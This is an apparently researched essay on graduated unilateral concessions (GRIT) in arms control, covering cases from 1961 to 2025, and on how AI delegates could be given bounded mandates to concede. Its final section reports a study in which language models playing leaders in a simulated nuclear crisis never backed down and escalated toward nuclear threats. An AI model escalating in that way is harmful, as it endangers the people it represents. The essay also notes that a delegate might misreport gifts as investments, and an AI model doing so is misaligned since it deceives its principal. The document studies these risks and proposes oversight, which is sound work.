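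Neither side lost its ability to defend itself, but the moratorium's collapse made it harder to win support for later ones. In October 1961, Atomic Energy Commission chairman Glenn Seaborg wrote to the secretary of state to oppose another uncontrolled halt, according to the U.S. Department of State's *October 1961*.

### Kennedy's halt in 1963

The best-known example of GRIT is Kennedy's promise on 10 June 1963 not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. According to the U.S. Department of State's *220. Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an official's summary from 1963, Kennedy made the promise partly because the government expected the Soviet Union to start a new series of atmospheric tests soon, while the United States would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964. The promise required very little sacrifice, because the United States could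 not have held atmospheric tests for about a year anyway and could still test underground.

Kennedy made the promise in a speech at American University in Washington. He also asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. Few people in his government knew about the promise or the talks beforehand.

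The Soviet response seemed quick and generous. Five days after the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, and within ten days the two sides had agreed on the hotline. On 2 July, Khrushchev offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, banned them. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, Matthew Bunn also lists reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear weapons material, and notes that the initiatives continued under President Johnson.

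Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment", and thought it stalled that autumn because it had worked too well. The Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives, and the American government had to answer them or spoil the new mood. The American government also feared losing control of the process, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching. Osgood's rules protect an initiator whose rival takes advantage, but they offer little help when the initiator's allies and voters are less willing to continue than the rival is.

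But much of the thaw was under way before the speech. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to nuclear war and, according to Burr and Montford, increased both sides' interest in a test ban. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) recounts that Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that December that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all". In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, jointly proposed sending senior representatives to Moscow, according to the U.S. Department of State's *276. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Khrushchev had accepted talks before Kennedy spoke. The New York Times considered his acceptance the "big new fact" in the announcement, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *TEST-BAN TALKS IN MOSCOW AGREED*.

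The dates and stated reasons for two other events that month suggest that they were not part of the exchange. The United States stopped challenging the credentials of Hungary's delegation to the United Nations, but it made that decision on 5 June, before the speech, and the American delegate linked it to a Hungarian amnesty for prisoners, according to The Press' *HUNGARY AT U.N* (1963). On 11 June the Soviet Union let the United Nations send observers to Yemen. The Soviet delegate said that Yemen and the United Arab Republic thought the observers might hamper further attacks on Yemen, according to The Press' *U.N. Observers To Go To Yemen* (1963).

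Khrushchev also had his own reasons to want a partial ban. It required no inspectors on Soviet territory, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was. He feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was determined to test. American officials had apparently told the Soviet ambassador that the United States was ahead in tactical nuclear weapons and that an atmospheric ban would help the Soviet Union catch up.

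Kennedy's speech probably still made a difference. The United States had proposed a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev refused to consider it until the late spring of 1963. He then praised the speech as the best by any president since Roosevelt, and within about four days he raised the possibility of a partial ban with the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak. The speech may have changed his mind, or given him a good moment to reveal that he had already changed it. Either way, it is poor evidence that a public gesture can start an exchange between rivals who are not talking, because Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had been communicating in secret.

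Kennedy does not seem to have been following Osgood's plan either. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found the book listed twice in Kennedy's papers, once as a copy sent by a man from Ann Arbor, but these listings do not show that Kennedy read it.

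The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, which benefited public health. But underground tests became routine, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to keep developing nuclear arms. The American military chiefs supported the treaty only on conditions that included further testing.

### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985–87

In July 1985, a few months after taking office, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the moratorium several times and kept to it for 19 months, even though the United States held more than 20 tests in that time. He ended it after another American test in February 1987.

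American officials doubted that Gorbachev was giving up much. As Bidgood and Revill explain, Soviet modernization had slowed by 1985, while the United States was building up its forces with a revived bomber programme and a new long-range missile. Some officials also believed that the Soviet Union had run unusually many tests just before halting them. President Reagan told reporters that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up.

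They suspected that Gorbachev also wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan. There was some basis for this, as a Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit describes how limits on testing could hold back American work on space-based weapons.

The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium made matters worse. He told Reagan in a private letter on 28 July and made it public the next day. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". The Americans did no better, and when they learned of the plan they rushed to invite Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada, so that they could announce the invitation as a counter to the "Soviet ploy". The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as a distraction.

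Matlock also recalled that many in the administration remembered Khrushchev breaking the testing moratorium in 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". The breach was still damaging Soviet credibility 24 years later, under a different leader.

Gorbachev did not get the joint halt he wanted, but talks on testing revived. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987. Each side visited the other's test site in January 1988, and they began joint verification experiments later that year. This work helped them ratify, in 1990, two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill give the moratorium some of the credit. But in September 1984, almost a year before the moratorium, Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites, so the verification work owed at least as much to his proposal.

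Gorbachev's persistence seems to have won over some of the public, as Osgood expected. Bidgood and Revill quote the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, who concluded that the moratorium improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few of Reagan's officials. But Reagan kept testing. Gorbachev also didn't persist in the way Osgood had in mind, since he repeated the same step in a field where the United States had unusually strong reasons not to follow. His other major proposal of the period, to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, was far too large for a suspicious rival to answer easily.

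### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched theatre nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms meant for a regional war. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, take its strategic bombers off alert, and cancel several weapons programmes. Bush intended to do all this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he listed parallel steps for it to consider.

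The armed services had little objection to losing most of these weapons. Some in the navy already wanted nuclear missiles off surface ships, and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The Gulf War had shown what precise conventional weapons could do, and Bush was looking for ways to reduce a large budget deficit. He also worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons after the failed coup against Gorbachev that August.

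An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the morning of the announcement, and Bush telephoned him later that day before appearing on television.

Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert, 134 of which carried several warheads each, and retired three more missile submarines with 48 launchers. Some of his steps, including a one-year halt to nuclear tests, went beyond Bush's suggestions. In January 1992, Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further measures one day apart.

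The evidence that Bush's step caused this response is unusually good. Gorbachev's list matched many of the items on Bush's. The diary of his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev records that many senior officials doubted the American offer and needed convincing, so not everyone had already accepted the cuts Gorbachev announced. Still, the Soviet economy was in crisis, weapons production was already falling, and one internal estimate put the savings from the cuts at 11 billion roubles. Bush's offer probably determined the timing and content of cuts that the Soviet Union would have found hard to avoid for long.

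Russia Matters describes 1991 as a second success for Osgood's approach. Bush followed several of its rules by announcing his steps publicly, inviting a response and not making the steps conditional on one. But he started with a very large concession, while Osgood would have started with a small one.

The initiatives covered thousands of warheads on each side but included no inspections to confirm that they were gone. For naval weapons, Bush promised to destroy "many" and Gorbachev "some", so even an inspector with full access could not have known how many should remain. Russia did not adopt everything Bush had proposed, and no treaty has ever limited these weapons.

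The later Soviet halt to nuclear testing had a better result than the one in 1985. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, it prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill for an American halt. The bill became law in October 1992, and the American moratorium was still in place when Bidgood and Revill published their study in 2026.

### Biological weapons after 1969

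The lack of verification did far more harm in the case of biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969 and restricted American research to defensive work such as immunization. His advisers thought he was giving up little, because they considered the weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and the United States kept its nuclear and chemical arsenals. He could also expect the step to ease some of the criticism at home and abroad, which had grown with the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

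Nixon apparently did not discuss the announcement with Soviet leaders beforehand. He asked other nations to follow and backed a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons. The United States began destroying its stocks in July 1971, with wide press coverage.

Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970, American officials saw signs that they might accept a separate ban on biological weapons. A year later the two governments put forward identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention, which they signed in 1972. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons probably contributed to the Soviet shift, but so did other pressures. Soviet relations with China were deteriorating, and both superpowers cared more about the nuclear talks, which an agreement might help.

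The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly continued and later expanded its weapons programme, which Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. It had reciprocated the 1969 US renunciation of biological weapons only in public, but anyone counting treaties would have recorded that renunciation as a success for unilateral restraint.

The Russian scholar Sergei Rogov later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. If he is right, some Soviet officers may have thought they were keeping up with a hidden American programme. The United States could withstand being deceived because it did not rely on biological weapons for its defence. A country without nuclear weapons might have been in much greater danger.

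### Three more recent moratoriums

In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which scatter debris in orbit. The UN General Assembly took up the commitment that year, and 54 companies in 17 countries later endorsed it. But Russia and China responded negatively. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao says he thinks Russia and China are more likely to oppose a sensible measure when the United States proposes it, and suggests letting countries outside the rivalry propose such measures. This might win wider support, but the state showing restraint would get less credit for it, which matters if the aim is to reassure a rival.

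Russia made its own offer in February 2019, the day after the United States announced it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It promised to keep the ground-launched missiles banned by the treaty out of any region where the United States had not deployed its own. The United States and its allies had accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, so they had reason to see this as an offer to stop after getting ahead. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022, and Russia ended it in August 2025.

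Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in the same annex, argues that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. He acknowledges that the slowdown may instead have happened because Russia lacked the industrial capacity to build the missiles.

Neither India nor Pakistan has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, despite repeated crises and the lack of a binding treaty on testing. Each country's halt makes the other's easier to maintain, although either might have stopped for its own reasons. Rabia Akhtar, also in the annex, thinks such steps help by making a rival's behaviour more predictable, but doubts that they necessarily lead to negotiated agreements. This mutual restraint has lasted but not expanded, as both countries have continued to modernize their forces.

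### When rivals reciprocate

Bidgood and Revill compared the initiatives of 1969, 1985 and 1991 to find out what makes reciprocation more likely.

| | 1969 | 1985 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of weapons development | The US saw little use for biological weapons | The US was building up while Soviet modernization slowed | Both sides had largely finished modernizing |
| Private notice to the rival | Apparently none | One day, by letter | A few hours, by briefing and telephone |
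| Relations | Hostile, but about to improve | Tense, with arms talks just resumed | Close |
| Rival's answer | Signed a treaty but kept a secret programme | Refused to stop testing | Announced extensive cuts within eight days |

One recommendation is that states act when both sides are at similar stages of modernization. A state halfway through a build-up has more to lose by stopping than one that has finished, and it will suspect a rival that proposes a halt at that point. This reasoning fits the different outcomes of 1985 and 1991, but it also makes successful initiatives harder to evaluate. Two states that have both finished building weapons have less reason to keep competing, so they might have cut back without an initiative.

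Bidgood and Revill also recommend telling the rival privately before going public. But Gorbachev gave Reagan more notice in 1985 than Bush gave Gorbachev in 1991, so the length of notice cannot explain why Bush's initiative succeeded and Gorbachev's failed. Bush's telephone call may have helped, because Gorbachev could ask questions and Bush could gauge his reaction. It probably helped more that the two men had known each other since 1985 and that their governments had signed a major arms treaty two months earlier.

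Bidgood and Revill suggest, based on the 1991 case, that rivals must already have a fair amount of trust and mutual respect to interpret an initiative correctly. This is a serious problem for GRIT, which Osgood designed for rivals who distrusted each other. The events of 1963, however, suggest that regular contact may be enough, even without much trust. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war only eight months before, but they had a private channel through which each could learn what the other wanted.

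Domestic politics on either side can help or hinder an initiative. Economic pressure made cuts attractive to both governments in 1991. By contrast, Reagan's officials disagreed about whether to engage with the Soviet Union on arms control, and most of them hardly knew Gorbachev. The study also finds that responses are often delayed or indirect. A state that gives up after a few months might miss a late response, but one that waits for years will find it increasingly hard to tell a response from a coincidence.

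### Do states reciprocate in general?

Famous cases overstate how often rivals reciprocate, because historians are more likely to write about a concession that led to a treaty than about one that nobody answered. Suppose states made 20 concessions and their rivals reciprocated four. If historians described all four successes but only two of the 16 failures, two-thirds of the cases they described would be successes, although the true rate was one in five.

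Leaders also choose when to make these initiatives. Some wait until the rival seems receptive, which makes initiatives look more effective than they would be at other times. Others act unilaterally because negotiations have failed, which makes initiatives look less effective.

Statistical studies reduce the first problem by including ordinary interactions between states as well as famous ones. *Three-Way Street*, by Goldstein and Freeman, covers relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over some 40 years and presents detailed evidence against critics who doubted that real governments behave as theories of reciprocity suggest.

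A government that was friendly last month will probably be friendly this month whatever its rival does, so two friendly governments can appear to be reciprocating when each is only continuing as before. To find reciprocity, researchers need to show that one side's past behaviour helps predict the other's, after allowing for the other's own habits. Governments may also anticipate each other, so a response could come before the step it responds to. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, criticized earlier research on these questions for specification and measurement errors, and for paying too little attention to China.

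Routine can also spread a state's response over time. Suppose B's friendliness each month equals 0.6 times its own level the month before plus 0.2 times A's. If A makes a single gesture worth 10, B responds with 2 the next month, 1.2 the month after and 0.72 in the third. The responses eventually add up to 5, half of what A gave, but a researcher who looked only one month ahead would see only 2. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995) used the evidence from *Three-Way Street* to build a model of US-China relations in which, as its title indicates, reciprocity is limited.

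Reciprocity does not seem to be limited to the superpowers. Earlier studies had detected it in only a few pairs of countries. *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018) applied a new method of detecting mutual influence to a large dataset of interactions between states, recorded at short intervals, and found reciprocity in many pairs.

These results support Osgood's assumption that governments respond to one another, but they don't test GRIT. Reciprocity includes answering hostility with hostility, as in an arms race. Many of the interactions in such data, including official visits and public statements, carry far less risk than dismantling missiles. Reactions to a shared event can also look like reciprocity. The Cuban missile crisis alarmed both governments, and if one had reacted a month before the other, the second would have appeared to be responding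 to the first. A better test would list every concession that states announced to hostile rivals, including those that went unanswered, and compare what the rivals did next with what they did in similar periods without concessions.

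## What an AI delegate may concede for its principal

An AI delegate that makes a concession gives up someone else's money or safety, and it loses nothing itself if the concession fails. By contrast, President Bush had command of the nuclear weapons he took off American surface ships in 1991, and he answered to Congress and the voters for the result.

Principals could do badly under the simplest rule, which forbids delegates to concede anything, because it could keep the delegates from cooperating. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish problems of control, where a delegate departs from its principal's wishes, from problems of cooperation, where the delegates work badly together. They show that failures of cooperation can leave the principals arbitrarily badly off even when control is perfect.

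One of their examples has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion cuts its value to 3 each. If both take the coast road, each gets nothing. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although they would average 4 by taking turns. Suppose these payoffs are also the passengers' payoffs. If one car then switches to the coast road, its own passenger loses 1 and the other passenger gains 3. Whether the car may do this depends on what its passenger can expect in return.

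Suppose the two cars meet every morning, and cars like the other one have usually conceded in return. Conceding today loses the passenger 1 but will probably gain them 3 tomorrow. Because the car expects its principal to benefit overall, a general instruction such as "keep my journeys short this month" is enough consent. An instruction to arrive as early as possible this morning is not enough, because the benefit would come only tomorrow.

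With 1 to lose and a net 2 to gain, conceding makes sense if the chance that the other car will return the favor is above one in three. But if the car knows nothing about the other car, it would be risking its passenger's time on a guess. The passenger should agree beforehand to the most time they are willing to lose this way.

If the cars will never meet again, conceding only lowers the passenger's payoff by 1. It still raises the two passengers' combined payoff, so a car that put the common good first might concede. A delegate should make this kind of concession only if its principal has specifically agreed to accept losses for other people's benefit, because otherwise it is giving away something the principal never offered. The car doesn't need such an agreement to pull over for an ambulance, because the passenger has no right to block the road.

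A principal can also consent only to losses it has the right to accept. A hospital may let its purchasing agent give up a discount, but it can't agree on its patients' behalf that they will go without a drug they need.

### A contest with no small step

Even with full consent, a delegate can use GRIT only if the contest gives it something small to concede. The economist Martin Shubik invented an auction that does not, and presented it as a model of escalation in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). Under the rules quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), the highest bidder wins the prize, but the runner-up also has to pay its own last bid.

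Suppose two delegates have bid 80 and 75 for a prize worth 100, and bids go up in steps of 5. The delegate at 75 loses 75 if it stops. If it bids 85 and its rival then stops, it comes out 15 ahead. Raising adds 10 to what it must pay, so raising is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will stop is more than one in ten. If the delegate raises, the rival faces the same choice, because it too can pay 10 more for a chance at 100. The calculation stays the same even after the bids pass 100 and the winner is certain to lose money. Shubik reported that when people played the game at parties, they often paid a total of three to five dollars for a one-dollar bill.

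Stopping at 75 may well be wise, since it saves both sides from further losses. But it can't be the first step in a series of reciprocal concessions, because it ends the contest. The rival takes the prize and has no further move in which to reciprocate. The delegate can't make a smaller concession either, because it can't lower its bid and any raise continues the escalation.

Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, worked out what fully rational bidders would do. In one equilibrium, once two bidders are competing, the runner-up raises with probability 1 − 2*δ*/*v*, where *δ* is the size of a step and *v* is the value of the prize. Here that probability is 90%, so after each raise there is a one-in-ten chance that the other bidder stops, which is just enough for the raise to break even. Starting from 80 and 75, the two would make nine more raises between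 them on average, adding 90 to the 155 they had already bid. In another equilibrium, someone opens with the minimum bid and nobody challenges it. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that observed escalation may be a failure of coordination, since there are many equilibria and the bidders have to settle on one.

A principal should therefore set a limit before the first bid. A person who plans to stop at 50 may reconsider on getting there, because the money already bid is gone either way. A delegate with no power to raise its limit can't bid past it. If everyone knows the limit, it may also prevent escalation. Ødegaard and Zheng note that in earlier models escalation disappeared when all bidders had the same budget, because they could reason backwards from the last bid anyone could afford.

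It isn't clear whether AI delegates would escalate as Shubik's party guests did. As of May 2026, nobody had published a comparison of language models with people in auctions where every bidder pays, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026).

### Contests that allow a small step

If the same two delegates met in a dollar auction every week, one could give up a whole prize as one step in a series, by letting the other take it for 5 one week and seeing whether the other did the same the next.

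Some auctions also let a delegate concede part of a prize. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a model in which each bidder pays its bid and gets a share of network capacity equal to its share of all the bids. If two bidders each value the whole capacity at 200, then in equilibrium each bids 50, gets half the capacity and makes a profit of 50. The table shows what happens if one delegate lowers its bid.

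| Delegate's bid | Rival's bid | Delegate's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 48.9 | 61.1 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 23.3 | 116.7 |

Cutting its bid from 50 to 40 loses the delegate only 1.1 if the rival ignores the cut, and gains it 10 if the rival follows. By the break-even formula for a single step, the rival therefore needs only about a 10% chance of following for the cut to break even. The loss is small because the delegate saves almost as much on its bid as it loses in capacity. Cutting the bid to 10 is four times as large a reduction, but loses 24 times as much if the rival doesn't follow. The delegate can lower one bid to 40, watch the next round, and go back to 50 if the rival hasn't followed.

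The rival gets 61.1 by staying at 50 and 60 by following, so it has a reason to follow only if it expects more rounds. The delegate also needs to see each rival's bid. When several language models played this game, they fell short of the best joint outcome if they could see only the total. Agreeing to bid low may harm the seller and break competition law.

One side can therefore make graduated concessions only if the contest is divisible, so it can give up part of what it is competing for, or repeated, so it can give up one round and see what happens in the next.

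*Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) shows how much players can achieve by dividing their concessions into steps in a game played only once. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Before playing, the players take turns permanently giving up options. Neither will give up defection outright, because the other would keep it and get 4. But suppose each can lower a cap on its probability of defecting, and after every step there is some chance that the reductions end and the game begins. Neither player knows which step will be the last, so both can have reason to continue.

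The steps must be smaller when the game is more likely to begin after each one. If that chance is 10%, the plan holds as long as no step cuts a cap to less than 37% of its previous level. If the chance is 50%, the limit is 67%, and if it is two-thirds or more, no reduction works. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2020) later modeled players who give up resources instead of options, and again found that the players could reach the desirable outcomes if they could give up a resource a fraction at a time.

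As an exception to the condition, an all-or-nothing concession can work if the side making it keeps another way to hurt a rival that doesn't respond. In another of Deng and Conitzer's examples, the players also have a "painful" option that is bad for both. One player gives up defection but can still choose the painful option, which would leave a defecting rival with 0.5. The rival does better by giving up defection too, after which both cooperate and get 3. A delegate with only one large thing to concede should therefore check what it could still withhold afterwards.

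### Ten thousand copies of one concession

A human negotiator who does a small favour for each new client can judge the clients one at a time, and will probably notice if people start taking advantage. But a firm may run thousands of copies of an AI model at once. Suppose a haulage firm's copies settle loading times at ports with other firms' agents, and each copy begins by giving a stranger a better slot, which loses the firm 1 unit. One such loss is trivial, but if 10,000 new counterparts never return the favour, the firm loses 10,000 units, even though every copy followed a sensible rule.

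If the copies of a delegate work for 10,000 different firms, each firm loses only one favour and may never notice. An exploiter who deals with every copy still collects 10,000 favours.

Copies also behave predictably. Anyone with access to the model can test opening messages in private, find the one that gets the largest concession, and reuse it everywhere. Conceding at random only partly helps. If copies did the favour for one stranger in ten, the same 10,000 exploiters would still get about 1,000 favours, and most honest strangers would get no first concession to reciprocate. It may work better to keep the rule for responding to reciprocation predictable, since honest counterparts need to rely on it, and make it hard to predict who gets the first concession and when.

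The 10,000 strangers may be one company with 10,000 accounts. The firm should therefore count concessions by verified owner and add them up across all copies of its delegate. Where it can't verify owners, it can ask newcomers for a deposit or a first favour. If what a newcomer gives is worth more than the favour it gets back, nobody gains by collecting one favour and abandoning the account.

A budget shared by all the copies limits the total loss, but exploiters may use it up first. Suppose the firm allows 200 favours and 1% of the 10,000 strangers are honest. If it grants the favours in the order they are requested, only about two will go to honest strangers.

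Reputation can help the delegate choose. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas under several arrangements meant to support cooperation. Cooperation that depended on repeated play fell sharply when the models' partners kept changing. The two most effective arrangements were contracts that tied payments to each player's actions and a neutral mediator that chose moves for players who handed over their decisions.

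A useful reputation record also needs more than a count of refusals. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it can matter whom a player refused to help, because a count alone does not distinguish players who punish cheats from the cheats themselves. An exploiter could also build up a good record by dealing with other accounts it controls, so delegates should give more weight to dealings with companies they can identify.

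### What a mandate could contain

Delegates often act too fast to ask permission for each step, so the principal has to decide in advance most of what they may concede. The haulage firm might give its agents the following mandate, with costs in the same units as before.

| Part of the mandate | Example |
|---|---|
| Concession budget | At most 200 a month across all copies, and at most 20 for any one company |
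| Permitted steps | Swap a loading slot for one up to two hours later, but never delay medicine or perishable food |
| Stopping rule | Offer nothing more after three unanswered steps, or after any step that the other company exploits |
| Record | Log each step, its estimated cost, the reason for it and what the other company did next |
| Report | Send the firm a weekly summary, and alert it at once if the agents spend a quarter of the budget in a day |
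| Approval | Ask a manager before any step the agent can't undo, such as giving up a permanent slot |

The *concession budget* is a limit, set by the principal, on what a delegate may give up to seek reciprocation. The firm should count each open concession against the budget at the largest loss it could cause. A separate program should block any step that would exceed the budget, because a delegate that underestimates the loss from a concession will also overestimate how much of the budget remains.

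The record lets the firm check whether other companies reciprocate its agents' concessions. If they return 5% of the favours, and the agents had assumed 40%, the firm should cut the budget or change the rule. The firm can also see whether a delegate has been describing concessions as investments when they were really gifts, because they went to companies it was unlikely to meet again.

### Does a mandate to concede weaken the delegate?

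A rival that knows a delegate has permission to concede may wait for it to do so. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls his early idea that a bargainer gains power over an adversary by binding itself, and that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". A delegate who really has no authority to give way is hard to push. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2009) shows that the dollar auction has an equilibrium in which one bidder always stops and the other always continues. A delegate known for stopping could therefore lose every prize.

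Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found experimental evidence for a similar effect. They used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate. Responders who used a delegate got a smaller share if the delegation was unobserved, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer. A company's rivals might make the same assumption about its AI delegate if they think of AI agents as agreeable.

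The danger is greatest when the mandate has no conditions. If the other companies know that an agent may give each of them up to 20, and expect it to eventually, they will hold out for all 20. If the agent offers 1 and concedes more only after the other company reciprocates, a company that holds out gets 1, or 3 if the agent makes three such offers before stopping. The firm can publish this rule and keep the size of the budget private, since GRIT doesn't require an initiator to reveal the most it would give. Requiring a manager's approval for anything larger also gives the agent some of the bargaining strength Schelling described, because the agent can't be talked into a concession it has no power to make.

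Publishing a delegate's instructions can even help its principal. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts between principals and delegates, any *Pareto optimal* outcome, one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, can become the only equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each principal could instruct its delegate to cooperate if the other delegate has an identical instruction, and otherwise to defect. Neither principal then risks cooperating while the other defects, and neither gains by changing its instruction. But the principals still have to choose among the Pareto optimal outcomes, and each may insist on the one it likes best.

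### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) offers a way around that disagreement. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates would otherwise have played. It makes the consequences less harmful when both delegates demand too much, without asking either to demand less.

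In one example, two countries claim the same oil-rich desert, and each lets a commission decide whether to send troops. If both send troops, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it takes the desert and gets a payoff of 2, while the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could instead tell their commissions to choose between pressing and dropping the claim, without raising an army. If both commissions press it, there is no war and each country actually gets 1, but the countries also tell the commissions to treat this outcome as worth −3.

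The commissions now face a game with the same structure as the old one, so they should make the same demands as before. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. Suppose each commission would have sent troops a quarter of the time, independently of the other. War would then have happened one time in 16, so the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds to see that they both gain.

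The pretence is essential because if the commissions acted on the harmless outcome's true value of 1, both would always press their claims. A country whose rival would have backed down would then get 1 instead of 2, so the change would no longer be safe for it. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, because an army that faced no opposing army would take the desert and more, leaving its own country with 5 and the other with −5.

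This suits AI delegates in principle, since a developer can specify an AI system's goals more directly than a parliament can specify an official's. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that each principal needs a good deal of insight into how the other's delegate makes decisions to be sure that the delegate is following the altered goals. They therefore study promises that outsiders can check afterwards from the players' actions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the delegates are instead programs that renegotiate when their usual strategies would lead to a bad outcome for both.

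In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments between the players. In one of their games, two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would normally never do this, but the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome. The players agree in advance which moves and payments will follow from each pair of choices. They then write down their choices and carry out the corresponding moves and payments.

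| Written choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

If the first player dares and the second swerves, for example, the second concedes completely and the first pays it 3 of the 8. If both dare, a random draw decides whether they really collide or both swerve. The new payoffs are half the old ones plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. A player who expected to win by daring still gets 5, so it has no reason to refuse the agreement. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made such agreements possible much more often.

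Principals can consent to these arrangements more readily than to a first concession, because neither side has to give anything up in the hope of a return. But most of them require both principals to agree beforehand, and Osgood designed GRIT for rivals who would not. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a unilateral version that comes closer to a GRIT initiative. Two robots share a resource, and one guards it closely because the other would steal from it. The second robot's owner commits that robot not to steal, and adjusts its goals so that it otherwise chooses between projects as before. The first robot then does better by relaxing its guard, and both owners gain. The owner who moves first has to prove that the robot can no longer steal, but doesn't have to rely on gratitude or public opinion.

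## How AI models behave when restraint is possible

A principal can permit an AI delegate to make concessions, but the delegate may never make any. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models in a simulated nuclear crisis and gave them eight ways to back down, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games.

### A crisis that punished concessions

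The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of one of two fictional nuclear powers. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and one of 30 actions. The action did not have to match the signal. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. A score of 0 meant returning all forces to where they stood before the crisis. The models did this in 6.9% of their moves and never chose an action with a negative score.

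In nine of the games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's highest action in a typical game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning) with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with deadlines. Claude Sonnet 4 typically peaked at about 850 in both kinds of game. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several older language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios.

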